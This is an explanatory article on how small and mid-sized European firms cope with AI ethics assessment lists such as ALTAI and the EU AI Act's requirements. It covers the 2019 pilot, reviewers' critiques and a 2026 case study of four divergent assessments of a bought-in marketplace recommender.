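# How small and mid-sized firms cope with AI ethics assessment checklists

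## What assessment lists ask, and which small firms must answer them

An AI ethics assessment list, or checklist, is a set of questions an organisation uses to judge its own AI system on matters such as safety, fairness, privacy and human control. Staff at the firm that built, bought or runs the system usually answer them. Governments and expert groups have published such lists since the late 2010s, mostly for voluntary use. The European Union has since made much of the best-known list into law for certain systems, and that law applies to a twelve-person software firm as well as a multinational.

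Small firms have a harder time with any list of this kind, mainly because they have fewer specialists. A large company can pass the questions to its lawyers and security team, but a firm of twelve probably has neither, so someone who would otherwise be writing code or talking to customers has to answer them.

### The seven requirements

The European list goes back to June 2018, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI with 52 members from universities, industry and civil society. In April 2019 the group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and list seven requirements for achieving it. According to the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), the group attached questions to each requirement to help firms put it into practice. It rewrote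 the questions after a trial in the second half of 2019 and presented ALTAI, the final version, on 17 July 2020.

The table gives one shortened ALTAI question for each requirement. It also gives the nearest binding requirement that the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, sets for systems it treats as high-risk.

| ALTAI requirement | A sample question | Nearest AI Act requirement |
|---|---|---|
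| Human agency and oversight | Is there a procedure to keep users from relying on the system too much? | Human oversight (Article 14) |
| Technical robustness and safety | How exposed is the system to cyberattack? | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) |
| Privacy and data governance | Did the firm use personal data to train or develop the system? | Data governance (Article 10) |
| Transparency | Do people who talk to a chatbot learn that it is a machine? | Information for deployers (Article 13); logging (Article 12) |
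| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Is there a strategy against unfair bias, both in the data and in the design? | Checks for bias in the data (Article 10) |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Does the system affect people's work? | None; voluntary codes of conduct only (Article 95) |
| Accountability | Can an auditor trace how the firm built the system and where its data came from? | Technical documentation (Article 11); logging (Article 12) |

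In *How to complete ALTAI*, the High-Level Expert Group on AI recommends that a team fill in the list, made up of developers, data scientists, procurement staff, the front-line staff who will work with the system, legal or compliance officers, and management. One person per role would take up half of a twelve-person firm, so in a small firm two or three people have to cover all six. If nobody knows an answer and the group's help page doesn't help, the group advises the firm to seek outside counsel.

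In some of the questions, the firm only describes its system. Its answers to others are used to generate recommendations, and in a third kind it rates its own compliance with the requirement. The web version of ALTAI then produces the recommendations and a chart of how well the firm judges its system to meet each of the seven requirements. Only the firm sees these results, and the expert group does not guarantee that a system with good scores is trustworthy. Outsiders therefore cannot object if a firm gives itself high marks, but the privacy also lets a firm admit its failings without risk.

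### From question to legal duty

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it said the requirements for high-risk systems came from the expert group's guidelines and were already normal practice for many diligent firms. The law that followed, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI by risk. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* describes four levels: a small set of banned practices, high-risk systems, limited-risk systems, and the many remaining systems that pose little or no risk. A system is high-risk if the Act lists its use as high-risk or if it is a safety part of a regulated product. The Commission's examples include exam scoring, credit scoring, robot-assisted surgery and software that sorts CVs for recruiters.

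Seven requirements apply to these systems, though they are a different seven from the expert group's:

- Risk management (Article 9): the firm identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, tests the result, and repeats this for as long as the system is in use.
- Data governance (Article 10): the data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.
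- Technical documentation (Article 11): the firm describes the system and how it meets the other requirements, before the sale.
- Logging (Article 12): the system records events automatically while it runs.
- Transparency (Article 13): the buyer gets instructions that cover what the system can do and where it fails.
- Human oversight (Article 14): a person can understand the output, override it and stop the system.
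- Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15): the system performs at a suitable level and withstands errors and attacks.

The expert group's requirements and the Act's binding requirements overlap a good deal. Risk management has no single counterpart on the expert group's list, because it is a procedure that runs across all of the group's requirements. The binding part of the Act omits the group's requirement on societal and environmental well-being altogether. The Act leaves most of privacy to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's existing data-protection law.

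A larger change lies in what a firm must do to satisfy each item. For bias, ALTAI asks whether the firm has a strategy against unfair bias, and the firm can simply answer "yes". Article 10 requires the firm to examine its data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The firm must then describe this work in its technical documentation and keep the file for ten years in case the authorities want to see it. This leaves a record that an outsider can read and dispute, though it does not guarantee that the system is fairer.

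### Providers, deployers and the size of a firm

How much of this a firm must do depends first on its role. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work, often one it bought. Nearly all the heavy duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider. A deployer of such a system must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them.

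A firm can also become the provider of a high-risk system without noticing. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, this happens when a firm gives an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose. For example, a shop could become a provider by setting up a general chatbot to sort its job applications.

A firm's size matters much less. The Act has no general exemption for small firms, but it gives them some relief based on size classes fixed in EU law. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document on small mid-cap companies* (2025) restates the upper limit for a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME). That limit and the lower classes come from a 2003 recommendation, and the top class comes from a recommendation of May 2025. To belong to a class, a firm must stay within the staff limit and at least one of the two financial limits.

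| Class | Staff | Annual turnover | Balance sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microenterprise | fewer than 10 | up to €2 million | up to €2 million |
| Small enterprise | fewer than 50 | up to €10 million | up to €10 million |
| Medium-sized enterprise | fewer than 250 | up to €50 million | up to €43 million |
| Small mid-cap | fewer than 750 | up to €150 million | up to €129 million |

Firms in the first three classes are SMEs. Ownership also matters, so a twelve-person subsidiary of a large group is normally not an SME. The small mid-cap is a newer category for firms that have just outgrown the SME definition. Older state-aid rules set its ceiling at 499 staff, and that figure still appears in documents. The European Commission estimates that the EU has around 31,000 firms with 250 to 499 staff and another 18,000 with 500 to 1,499, out of some 26 million enterprises.

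### Two example firms

Two invented firms, each with 12 staff, illustrate the cases. Firm A has €1 million in yearly revenue and sells software that ranks job applicants. Firm B runs a shop, and its website has a chatbot bought from a supplier. Both are small enterprises, slightly too big to count as microenterprises, which affects the relief available to them.

Firm A is the provider of a high-risk system. The Act exempts some systems in the listed areas from the high-risk label if they pose no significant risk, but it never exempts a system that profiles people, and ranking applicants is profiling. Using ALTAI is optional for Firm A, but it must complete the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. For recruitment software, the provider carries out this check itself, with no outside inspector.

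Firm A first needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, records and corrections. It checks that these procedures satisfy the Act, compares its technical documentation with the requirements above, and confirms that it developed the product as documented. Then it signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and registers it in an EU database. It must keep monitoring the system after the sale. If it neglects these duties, the authorities can take the product off the market and fine the firm. Fines are generally capped at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For an SME the lower of the two applies, which for Firm A is €30,000. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed the date on which these duties begin.

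Firm B is a deployer, and its chatbot is not high-risk. Like every firm, it must avoid the banned practices, and the GDPR applies to whatever customers type into the chat window. The chatbot's provider must make sure that customers know they are talking to a machine. Firm B does not have to complete any AI assessment list. It could still fill in ALTAI, which the expert group wrote for organisations that buy or use AI as well as for those that develop it, but only its supplier could answer some questions about training data and security.

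### How many firms are like A, and how many like B

AI use among European firms is growing fast, and small firms trail large ones. In 2025, 20% of EU businesses used AI (Eurostat, *Digitalisation in Europe*, 2026), up from 13.5% in 2024 (Cyprus Mail, *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement*, 2025). In 2024, 41% of large firms used AI, compared with 21% of medium-sized firms and 11% of small firms (10 to 49 staff), according to Eurostat figures cited in Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026). The survey excludes microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff.

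In Ireland, 57.7% of large firms, 28.6% of medium-sized firms and 17.2% of small firms used AI in 2025, according to the national statistics office, the CSO. In Germany, the share of all firms using AI rose from 26% to 37% within a year, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Retail-News reported in *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen in Deutschland nutzt inzwischen KI* (2026) that this included 73% of large firms and 33% of small ones. The German figure for small firms is three times the EU figure of two years before, but the two cover different countries, so they don't show a trend for small firms in Europe.

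A Eurobarometer poll from October 2026 found an even higher share, 42 per cent (EUbusiness, *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI*, 2026). That figure is not comparable with Eurostat's because it covers SMEs and mid-caps that use AI or algorithmic management (software that helps direct staff).

Eurostat's *Use of EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technology* (2026) gives cost, economies of scale and a lack of expertise as likely reasons why small firms lag. The same factors would make an assessment list hard to complete.

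Most of these firms resemble Firm B. Figures on who builds AI and who buys it are scarce, but Spain's statistics institute, INE, has surveyed firms on this. In an early round, when only 8.3% of Spanish firms used AI, about a quarter of those users had AI developed by their own employees. The share was 21.8% among small users and 33.9% among large ones. The overall share was nearly the same, 25.7%, in another INE round. The early figures imply that roughly 1.5% of all small Spanish firms had AI developed in-house, against 11% of large ones. Even fewer would have sold it to others, as Firm A does.

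Firms that adopted AI recently are probably even more likely to buy it or use free tools. Engels and Scheufen (2026) found in *KI in Unternehmen* that six in ten German firms in industry and related services now use AI, up from just under four in ten in 2024, and that they often use only free tools.

### Practice, paper and the advantage of size

One dispute about firms like these is whether an assessment changes anything besides the paperwork. When Firm A reaches the ALTAI question about users who rely on the system too much, it might redesign the screen so that a recruiter has to open an application before rejecting it. Or it might just add a sentence to the manual and answer "yes". The second response is box-ticking, in which the firm completes the assessment but leaves the system and its own way of working unchanged. The finished form can look the same either way, so the evidence has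 to come from comparing the product or how people work before and after the assessment.

The other dispute is about whether the burden moves business toward large providers. Much compliance work is the same whether a product has ten customers or ten thousand, so a large provider can spread it over more sales, whatever the total cost. Firm A might drop its product, employers might prefer a large supplier whose documents are ready, and Firm B might choose its next chatbot the same way. The expert group made the opposite argument when it wrote of "responsible competitiveness". Buyers have little reason to trust an unknown firm of twelve people, and a completed assessment gives them one. Which effect is stronger depends on how buyers behave, and a firm's own checklist answers don't show that.

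## The 2019 trial of the EU's assessment list

The EU's expert group published a draft assessment list with its 2019 guidelines and asked organisations to try it out before settling the wording. The European Commission extended the group's mandate by a year, which gave the group time to run the trial and rewrite the list.

### How the trial ran

The trial ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019, and more than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Stakeholders can include universities, public bodies and campaign groups as well as firms, so the number of firms was probably lower.

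Participants gave feedback in three ways. Those who registered could fill in an online survey, with one questionnaire for technical people and another for everyone else. The expert group also held in-depth interviews with companies, fifty according to DataEthics' *New Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*. Anyone could also post comments and examples of good practice on the European AI Alliance, an online forum the Commission set up for people interested in its AI policy.

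The High-Level Expert Group on AI summed up the feedback as four areas for improvement: feasibility, content, structure, and the list's relation to existing rules and best practices. It gave no figures for how many participants raised each one. It did publish the changes it made in response, and most of them fit one of the four areas fairly well:

- On feasibility, the group shortened the list so that people would need less effort to get through it.
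- On content, it rewrote questions to make them easier to understand and cut adjectives that readers could interpret in different ways.
- On structure, it removed overlapping questions and added jumps, so that a firm can pass over follow-up questions that don't apply to it.
- On existing rules, it separated legal obligations from recommendations.

The last change matters most to a firm without a lawyer. The guidelines did not explain how to comply with the law, and the European Commission noted that nothing in them counted as legal advice, although every existing law still applied. A twelve-person firm using the draft would have had to work out for itself which questions covered legal duties and which covered good practice.

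### One requirement before and after

The table shows how much the accountability questions changed between the 2019 draft and the 2020 version, comparing five points in shortened form. Inside Global Tech's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) reproduces four of the 2020 questions in full.

| Point | 2019 draft | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Can someone trace and check what the system did? | The same, plus how the firm developed it, where the training data came from and what effects it had |
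| Independent audit | Can an outsider audit the system, if it affects fundamental rights or safety? | Can an independent third party audit the system? |
| Trade-offs, such as privacy against accuracy | How does the firm decide on them, and does it document the decision? | A follow-up to the question on monitoring |
| Redress | Is there an adequate set of mechanisms for redress after harm? | If the system can harm individuals, did the firm build in "redress by design"? |
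| Monitoring | No question about the list itself | Does the firm keep checking the system against this list? |

Each version has about a dozen accountability questions, counting follow-ups, so this part of the list hardly got shorter. Some of the wording did improve. The redress question no longer contains the word "adequate", which a firm could have read however it liked. The replacement term, "redress by design", means that the firm builds a way to complain and get a remedy into the system from the start, but a shop owner would probably have to look it up.

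The audit question became shorter but broader. In the draft it concerned only systems that affect fundamental rights or safety, and the final version has no such limit. Firm B, the shop with a bought-in chatbot, could have skipped the question in 2019 but not in 2020. The jumps may also cause a firm that doesn't monitor its system against the list to miss the trade-off question, which is now a follow-up.

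Published counts of the questions in the finished list differ. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine* (Amram, Cignoni and colleagues, 2022), a paper on hospital software, counts 63, while *Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Gavornik, Podroužek and colleagues, 2022) counts more than one hundred. The difference probably comes from how the papers count follow-up questions, which have numbers such as 18.5 in the hospital paper. By either count, answering every question carefully takes a firm several days, and likely longer if it must first find the answers.

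### Who took part, and what that leaves open

The Commission's and the expert group's published accounts do not break down participants by firm size. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* describes the interviewees as "representative organisations" that could give detail on different sectors, so they seem to have been chosen by sector. When the final list came out, a Commission statement carried by EU Reporter mentioned small and medium-sized enterprises only in the hope that they too would benefit from a balanced policy on AI.

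The trial therefore can't show whether a firm of twelve people found the list harder than a bank did, or whether small firms gave up more often. A mixed group reported the problem that would interest small firms most, feasibility, and it's unclear how many of that group were small firms.

The participants were also volunteers, who registered for the survey or answered a call for interest to be interviewed. A firm with no staff to spare is unlikely to sign up to test an ethics questionnaire, so the volunteers probably had more time and more interest in the subject than most small firms. If they had trouble getting through the list, the typical small firm would presumably have had more trouble, though no one measured this.

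The trial tested whether people could use the list, and the published findings are all about its wording, length and layout. Nobody compared a firm's products or way of working before and after the assessment, so the trial doesn't show whether using the list changed either.

### What reviewers made of the finished list

Most of the detailed criticism of ALTAI came after its release, from researchers who had read it closely or used it with project teams.

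Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023) give the fullest review in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*. They welcome the list (ALTAI) because much earlier work on AI ethics had stopped at principles, and organisations too often treated stating principles as enough. ALTAI instead directs a firm's attention to its own procedures. It covers nearly all the issues, and its recommendations give beginners somewhere to start.

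Gavornik and colleagues at the Kempelen Institute, a research institute in Bratislava, reached a similar view in a different way, by running ethics assessments with several teams, including one working on facial recognition and one on software that detects sentiment in social media posts. They found that the questions worked well as the basis for a discussion in which a team puts its system's risks into words.

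The recommendations the team received at the end were less useful. One that Gavornik and colleagues quote is "Establish mechanisms to ensure fairness in your AI system". If Firm A answered that it had no strategy against bias in its ranking software, it would not learn from this advice what to change. Gavornik and colleagues conclude that such recommendations do not help a team devise concrete measures.

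The web tool's chart shows a score from 0 to 5 for each requirement, but Radclyffe and colleagues point out that users cannot see how much each question counts or what the tool does with written answers. A firm that scores 2 for transparency can't tell which answer lowered its score or whether 2 is a bad result for a firm of its kind.

Radclyffe and colleagues worry most that ALTAI holds a startup to the same standard as a multinational, so a young firm may score poorly even though its procedures suit its stage. They expect such firms to keep their results private or avoid the tool, and so to lose the trust that openness might have earned them. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the tool's design and did not ask any startups. A low score also does no harm while only the firm can see it, but the objection becomes serious once customers ask for the chart of its results.

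The proposed remedy is to let firms compare their results with those of others of similar sophistication, in the same field or in the same place, much as credit and car safety ratings allow comparisons. This would help a small firm more than a score alone. But it would require many firms to share results that ALTAI currently keeps confidential, and those with the lowest scores would have the least reason to do so.

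Radclyffe and colleagues also object that the assessment ignores how risky a system is. They contrast software that allocates aircraft seats with software that controls the flight. Firm B has to answer more questions than its shop chatbot warrants, while Firm A can get the same chart as Firm B for software that affects people's careers. The AI Act later addressed this by sorting systems into risk levels.

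The list also recommends that a firm first assess its system's impact on fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression and protection from discrimination, so a small firm that followed all the instructions would have two assessments to complete. Radclyffe and colleagues note that private firms rarely assess this impact, that the tool does not include such an assessment, and that a bad result has no effect on the ALTAI score.

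### Quick to fill in, slow to answer

Reports conflict on how hard the list is to use. Partners in SHAPES, an EU-funded project that tested health and care technology for older people, found the web tool reliable and easy to use, according to *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*. Other EU projects told ETAPAS, a project on ethical technology in public administration, that the instructions were complex and took too much time. They said most questions looked simple at first but required infrastructure, tools and expertise that small firms and startups might not have. They also reported that respondents skipped many questions and tended to answer defensively.

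Both accounts can be right, because a firm can complete the list quickly without answering it well. Most of the questions are multiple choice, and ETAPAS rates ALTAI as quicker to complete than its own method. Amram, Cignoni and colleagues argue that a yes or no is not enough for a proper assessment. On safety, for instance, the developer should be able to justify choosing one safeguard over another and should have a fallback plan. That takes a good knowledge of security and safety standards, but a firm can tick the box without it.

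The defensive answers suggest that some people treated the list as an exam even though nobody outside would see the result. ETAPAS also found a concern in the legal literature that committees could manipulate their answers to look compliant and gain in reputation. That concern is hypothetical, whereas people who used the list reported the defensive answers and skipped questions. The projects concluded that outside reviewers should check the results.

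Radclyffe and colleagues agree that nobody should assess their own work, though they grant that self-assessment is simple and cheap. For a twelve-person firm, cost may be the deciding factor. An outside reviewer would catch overly generous answers, but the firm would have to pay for an assessment it could otherwise do for free.

The ETAPAS project was developing a rival method and compared it with ALTAI, so it had an interest in finding faults in ALTAI. It does not report how many people gave feedback, and its remark about small firms is a judgement by project participants, who were not necessarily from small firms. Its evidence does fit the trial's findings on feasibility, however, which suggests that the revision had not solved the problem.

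### Attempts to cut the list or adapt it

The expert group designed the list so that firms could pick the elements that suit their system and add others depending on their sector. But firms have to understand the questions before they can choose among them, so several research groups tried to make some of those choices for them.

Dignum, Nieves and colleagues (2021) at Umeå University in Sweden made the most drastic cut, reducing ALTAI to 15 questions on users, technology and governance in *An Abbreviated Assessment List to Support the Responsible Development and Use of AI*. They wrote it mainly for AI4EU, an EU project with a shared catalogue of AI applications, and also offered it to organisations as a quick scan. Each question lists its possible answers, which earn 2, 1 or 0 points. On user support, for example, complete help inside the system earns 2 points, help on a website 1, and no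 help 0. This removes much of the guesswork in ALTAI's scoring, and a small team could probably finish the list in an afternoon.

However, the short list leaves out any question about whether the system is accurate. Its only reference to unfair bias is the word "non-discrimination" in a question that also covers safety, health and freedom of association. Firm A's main risk is that its software ranks some groups of applicants unfairly, and the firm could complete the list without testing for that.

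The scoring also reflects the catalogue that the list was written for. A system earns 2 points if its code and development are open-source and none if the code is closed. Firm A sells its software and probably keeps the code private, so it would lose points for an ordinary business decision. Dignum and colleagues say that their list reflects an organisation's understanding and concern more than the quality of its system, is not evidence of legal compliance, and does not replace the full assessment.

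Gavornik and colleagues instead added steps to ALTAI. Before answering the questions, the team identifies everyone the system affects, including people who never use it, and notes how much each group stands to gain or lose and how aware the group is of this. The team also maps where the data comes from and where it goes. After answering the questions, it enters each risk in a table, scores its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, and writes down a countermeasure.

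In Gavornik and colleagues' facial recognition example, one risk was that operators would trust the machine too much. The risk was scored 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact, and the countermeasures were training courses on the cases where recognition is unreliable and guidelines on accuracy in particular uses. ALTAI has a question about the same danger, but a firm can answer it with a yes, while the table leads to a specific task that someone can later check. Filling in the table takes longer, and Gavornik and colleagues led these sessions themselves. Firm A would have to find its own facilitator or do without one.

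ETAPAS studied ten existing frameworks, including ALTAI, and built its own method for public bodies. It mostly replaced questions of judgement with questions of fact, such as whether the organisation has carried out an impact assessment. This makes box-ticking a little harder, because a false answer is harder to defend than an overly favourable opinion of one's own work. Teams are supposed to repeat the assessment about every six months, starting at the design stage. In trials on four public-sector projects, including a Norwegian municipal chatbot, the teams needed support and a lot of time.

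The trial participants wanted less work, but most of the later improvements gave firms more. Only the Umeå list reduced the work, and it dropped some of the questions that matter most for a high-risk product.

Six EU research projects tried to get around this by keeping ALTAI and explaining it better. In April 2022 they formed a working group, known as ICT49 after their shared funding call, and drew on their own experience and surveys of ALTAI users to write guidance. The guidance explains the questions further, suggests tools, and gives worked examples from the projects, so that a firm can see how others in a similar position answered. Researchers in a study cited by the SHAPES partners had asked for a similar collection of experiences and good examples because they were unsure whether the definitions covered their work and how the recommendations applied to it.

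AI4Europe's *ALTAI assessment tailoring approach* says the working group wrote the guidance because SMEs, "or even big firms", often find it difficult to put ALTAI into practice and adapt it to their sector. It gives no numbers and does not say which group struggles more. If large firms have trouble too, a lack of specialists can't be the whole explanation, and some of the difficulty must come from questions that are too general for any particular product. Worked examples should help firms of any size with that problem, but they can't make up for a small firm's lack of security expertise and staff time.

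## Four assessments of one marketplace's recommender, 2026

Most firms that use AI buy it, and a buyer often knows little about how the product works. A shorter checklist or worked examples can't supply that knowledge. In *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud (2026), of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, studied one such buyer and compared four separate ALTAI assessments of the same bought-in product.

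### The product and its assessors

The anonymous firm runs a Norwegian website where people buy and sell used goods. Its recommender, which the firm bought ready-made, suggests products to visitors based on their interests, browsing, past purchases and demographics. The firm also uses AI for search and to help sellers list items from a photo, so the researchers first had to decide what to assess. They mapped the steps a buyer goes through, from searching for an item to tracking the parcel, and chose to assess only the recommender.

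The three researchers had backgrounds in human–computer interaction, machine learning and data protection. They studied the list together, and each answered the questions on human agency and oversight as a trial. They discussed how they had interpreted those questions, then each completed the whole list alone. At the firm, a senior manager and a senior technical employee filled it in together.

The researchers had no full description of the recommender's design, and no documents on its training data, accuracy, bias or security tests. The firm's staff could not answer several questions about how it works either. The technical lead said, "we have bought standard off-the-shelf products". The researchers did not ask the supplier for its documents because they wanted to try the list with the information a buyer normally has, so a persistent buyer might do somewhat better.

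Tokas and colleagues do not give the firm's headcount or turnover, so it may or may not be an SME. Two senior people answered for the whole firm, which could happen at a company of twelve or of several hundred. The study is evidence about firms that buy AI, whatever their size. A larger buyer would have more people to interpret the questions, but it wouldn't know what data the supplier had used.

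### Scores from zero to four for the same product

The table gives approximate scores out of 5. A dash means that the paper's text does not mention that score individually. Tokas and colleagues say that most of Analyst 2's scores were around 3, so individual entries in that column may be slightly off.

| Requirement | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 | Analyst 3 | The firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | low to middling | about 3 | – | 1 to 1.5 |
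| Technical robustness and safety | low | about 1.5 | low | 1 to 1.5 |
| Privacy and data governance | middling | about 3 | – | about 4 |
| Transparency | 0 | about 3 | about 3 | about 4 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 0 | about 3 | below 1 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | low to middling | about 3 | 3.5 to 4 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Accountability | low to middling | about 3 | about 3 | 1 to 1.5 |

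The transparency scores cover most of the scale. Robustness is the only requirement that all four assessors scored low, and they may have agreed only because none of them had seen a security test or an accuracy figure.

The firm gave itself high scores on privacy and transparency but no more than 1.5 on the other five requirements, and it scored four of those much lower than Analyst 2 did. This is some evidence against the worry that firms exaggerate when they assess themselves, but the firm took part anonymously and had little to gain from a good result.

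The High-Level Expert Group on AI says the scores are meant only to help an organisation find areas for improvement. They don't do that reliably here. Going by the lowest score, Analyst 1 would start with transparency and fairness, Analyst 2 with robustness and Analyst 3 probably with fairness, while the firm would have five weak areas to choose from.

### Why the assessors disagreed

Part of the explanation is that ALTAI's web tool has no "don't know" option and gives people little room to mark a question as irrelevant or record their assumptions. The assessors had to make their best guess, and the chart doesn't distinguish guesses from known facts. Analyst 1's zero for fairness could mean that the recommender has no protection against bias, or that Analyst 1 had seen no evidence of it. With the same lack of evidence, someone who assumes that a widely sold product is in reasonable order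 would score it much higher.

The assessors also had access to different information. The firm knows what it tells its customers and how it handles their data, while outsiders can see only part of this, which may explain its high marks on transparency and privacy.

Some questions also call for a value judgement. Tokas and colleagues point out that, with good documents, an assessor could check most answers on robustness, but two people with identical facts may still disagree about fairness or the effect on society. Better documents would reduce disagreements caused by missing information, but a team can only record its differences over values. The study cannot separate the two causes. The assessors disagreed most about transparency, which is largely a question of fact, so missing information probably mattered at least as much as differing values. This evidence is weak because there were only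 four assessors.

The wording of such questions causes trouble even for people who know their system well. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) asked 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff to work out an AI system's risk level under the AI Act with an online questionnaire. The first 11 used it on real projects of their own while researchers watched, and only half of those who gave feedback felt confident using it without help. Several had considered how someone might misuse their system when the question was about its intended use. In the second group of 67, 21 people had difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question on whether other EU product law also covers the system and requires an outside inspection.

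Schnitzer and colleagues argue that their set-up resembles a small firm because participants worked without the company's in-house specialists. The comparison is only partly fair, because many participants were engineers or data scientists, and a shop owner would probably find the questions harder. Participants could also ask for an expert's contact details, though only 9% of the second group did. The study also measured how participants felt about their answers, not whether the answers were right.

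### "Very little useful"

Tokas and colleagues asked the marketplace nine follow-up questions and published two of the answers. One question was whether the analysis had helped the firm evaluate the recommender's quality and functionality, and whether it had given any insight that would affect the service. The firm answered "Very little useful" and explained that the questions seemed to suit AI companies, which typically develop their own algorithms or build their core product on AI. When they asked for suggestions, the firm had none and called the method very thorough.

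The first question was not quite fair to ALTAI, which covers trustworthiness rather than product quality. A firm could learn something about discrimination and still give that answer. But the firm could also have named an insight that would affect its service, and it didn't. The published answers mention no change to the recommender, the firm's way of working or its dealings with the supplier, so the only change they show is in what the firm had written down.

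The researchers have a better opinion of the exercise. They report that going through the list gave them a shared understanding of the requirements and raised concerns they might otherwise have missed, such as the risk that a recommender favours items that are already popular, or discriminates if it uses demographic data. They conclude that the list is useful for structuring a discussion, provided nobody treats the score as a measurement.

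Both verdicts are believable, because the researchers and the firm did different things. The researchers study trustworthy AI professionally and met to compare their interpretations. The two people at the firm filled in a form and got a chart and some advice. The advice included "Inform users as soon as possible if some new threats are detected" and a suggestion to provide a stop button, which makes little sense on a shopping site. It also told the firm to secure the system against attacks throughout its life. When a firm buys its recommender, the supplier has to do most of that work. The buyer can ask for a test report, put a condition in the contract or change supplier, but the recommendations are the same for buyers and developers.

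### A "don't know" option and questions for buyers

Tokas and colleagues conclude that ALTAI works best on a system that the firm developed itself, or whose supplier shares everything. The system should also be clearly separate, and important enough for questions about human oversight and emergency stops to make sense. Their marketplace meets none of these conditions, and neither would most small firms that use AI.

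They ask for six changes to the tool:

- more detailed guidance on each requirement and its questions
- a visible link between each recommendation and the answers that led to it
- a way to give some requirements more weight, depending on the use
- a way for people to state how sure they are, with that uncertainty carried through to the results
- different versions of the process for different roles, such as developers and firms that integrate a bought component
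- help at the start with deciding exactly what to assess

Separate questions for buyers would help a small firm most, because they would reduce its work. A confidence rating would take a few seconds per question and show which scores are based on guesses.

They ask much more of people who use the list as it stands. They want a team that includes, where possible, developers, operators, experts in the field and representatives of end users to go through the answers in several rounds. Firm B, the twelve-person shop with the chatbot, can't do that, but two of its employees could answer separately and compare, which would at least show where they are guessing.

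The study covers one component at one firm. Tokas and colleagues think its scores are of no use for judging AI in banking, health or energy, and expect only the lessons about the process to apply elsewhere.

### Earlier tests with people who build AI

Two older exercises put ALTAI to the people who develop a system, and they had a different problem with it.

In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) applied the list to a driver-assistance system that brakes when it detects a pedestrian. The system was a research prototype, and the supplier, "Company X", was fictional. Two of the eight researchers drafted the assessment, two more revised it with ethics in mind, and four people from an engineering firm checked it from an industrial point of view.

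They found ALTAI largely applicable. Most of the work was in robustness and safety, where car suppliers already follow strict standards. They thought the right safety and security certificates would satisfy the list. They set aside several parts as irrelevant, including the questions about people becoming too attached to an AI system and the whole requirement on societal and environmental well-being.

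This result is much more positive than the Norwegian one, as I would expect. Company X builds its own system, so it knows where the training images come from.

Because the company is fictional, it can meet any requirement on the checklist. It has a data protection officer, fairness training for every employee and outside auditors, all of which a real twelve-person supplier would have to pay for.

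Even so, Company X could not answer everything. Borg and colleagues left the car maker to answer the questions on accessibility and on explaining the system to drivers, since a braking component doesn't interact with the driver. The supplier lacked answers about the product's users and the Norwegian buyer about how the product works, which suggests that ALTAI's questions fit best when one organisation knows both.

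Borg and colleagues asked for versions of the list for different development stages and industries. They also wanted fewer overlapping questions, although the expert group had already removed some after the 2019 trial. In 2026 the SINTEF researchers were still asking for examples from particular industries. Borg and colleagues expected car makers to demand such assessments from their suppliers, which would make a voluntary list compulsory in practice for a small supplier.

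The other exercise took place in the Human Brain Project, a research programme with more than 100 partners and over €400 million in EU funding. Stahl and Leach (2022), in *Assessing the ethical and social concerns of artificial intelligence in neuroinformatics research*, turned ALTAI into an online survey for the project's researchers. They analysed 115 responses. Of these, 40 came from people who worked with AI, and 14 of those 40 had systems that could affect users or society. When asked about risks, several respondents said the answer depended on the application, which did not exist yet. Stahl and Leach concluded that the list can alert people to problems but is useful only alongside other measures, such as laws, standards and ethics reviews.

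### Questions only the supplier can answer

Firm B has the same problem as the marketplace and fewer people to handle it. It can answer ALTAI's accountability questions on monitoring and redress, but not those on how the supplier traced the development process and sourced the training data. It probably doesn't know whether an independent party could audit the system.

The firm can then guess, leave the question blank or repeat what the supplier's website says. The SINTEF assessors guessed, and the EU projects that gave feedback to ETAPAS reported many skipped questions. Copying the supplier's claims is the easiest way to get a good score, though none of these studies recorded a firm doing it. A later reader of the form can spot a blank but can't tell a guess or a copied claim from something the firm has checked.

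The obvious remedy is to ask the supplier. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined how AI suppliers answered a standard form of 23 open questions agreed on by American state and local governments. The researchers scored 39 completed forms for how much they disclosed, on a scale of 1 to 3.

Suppliers did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 forms getting full marks. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest mark, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Another 21 forms contained no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. Some suppliers left fields blank, as a small buyer might on its own checklist.

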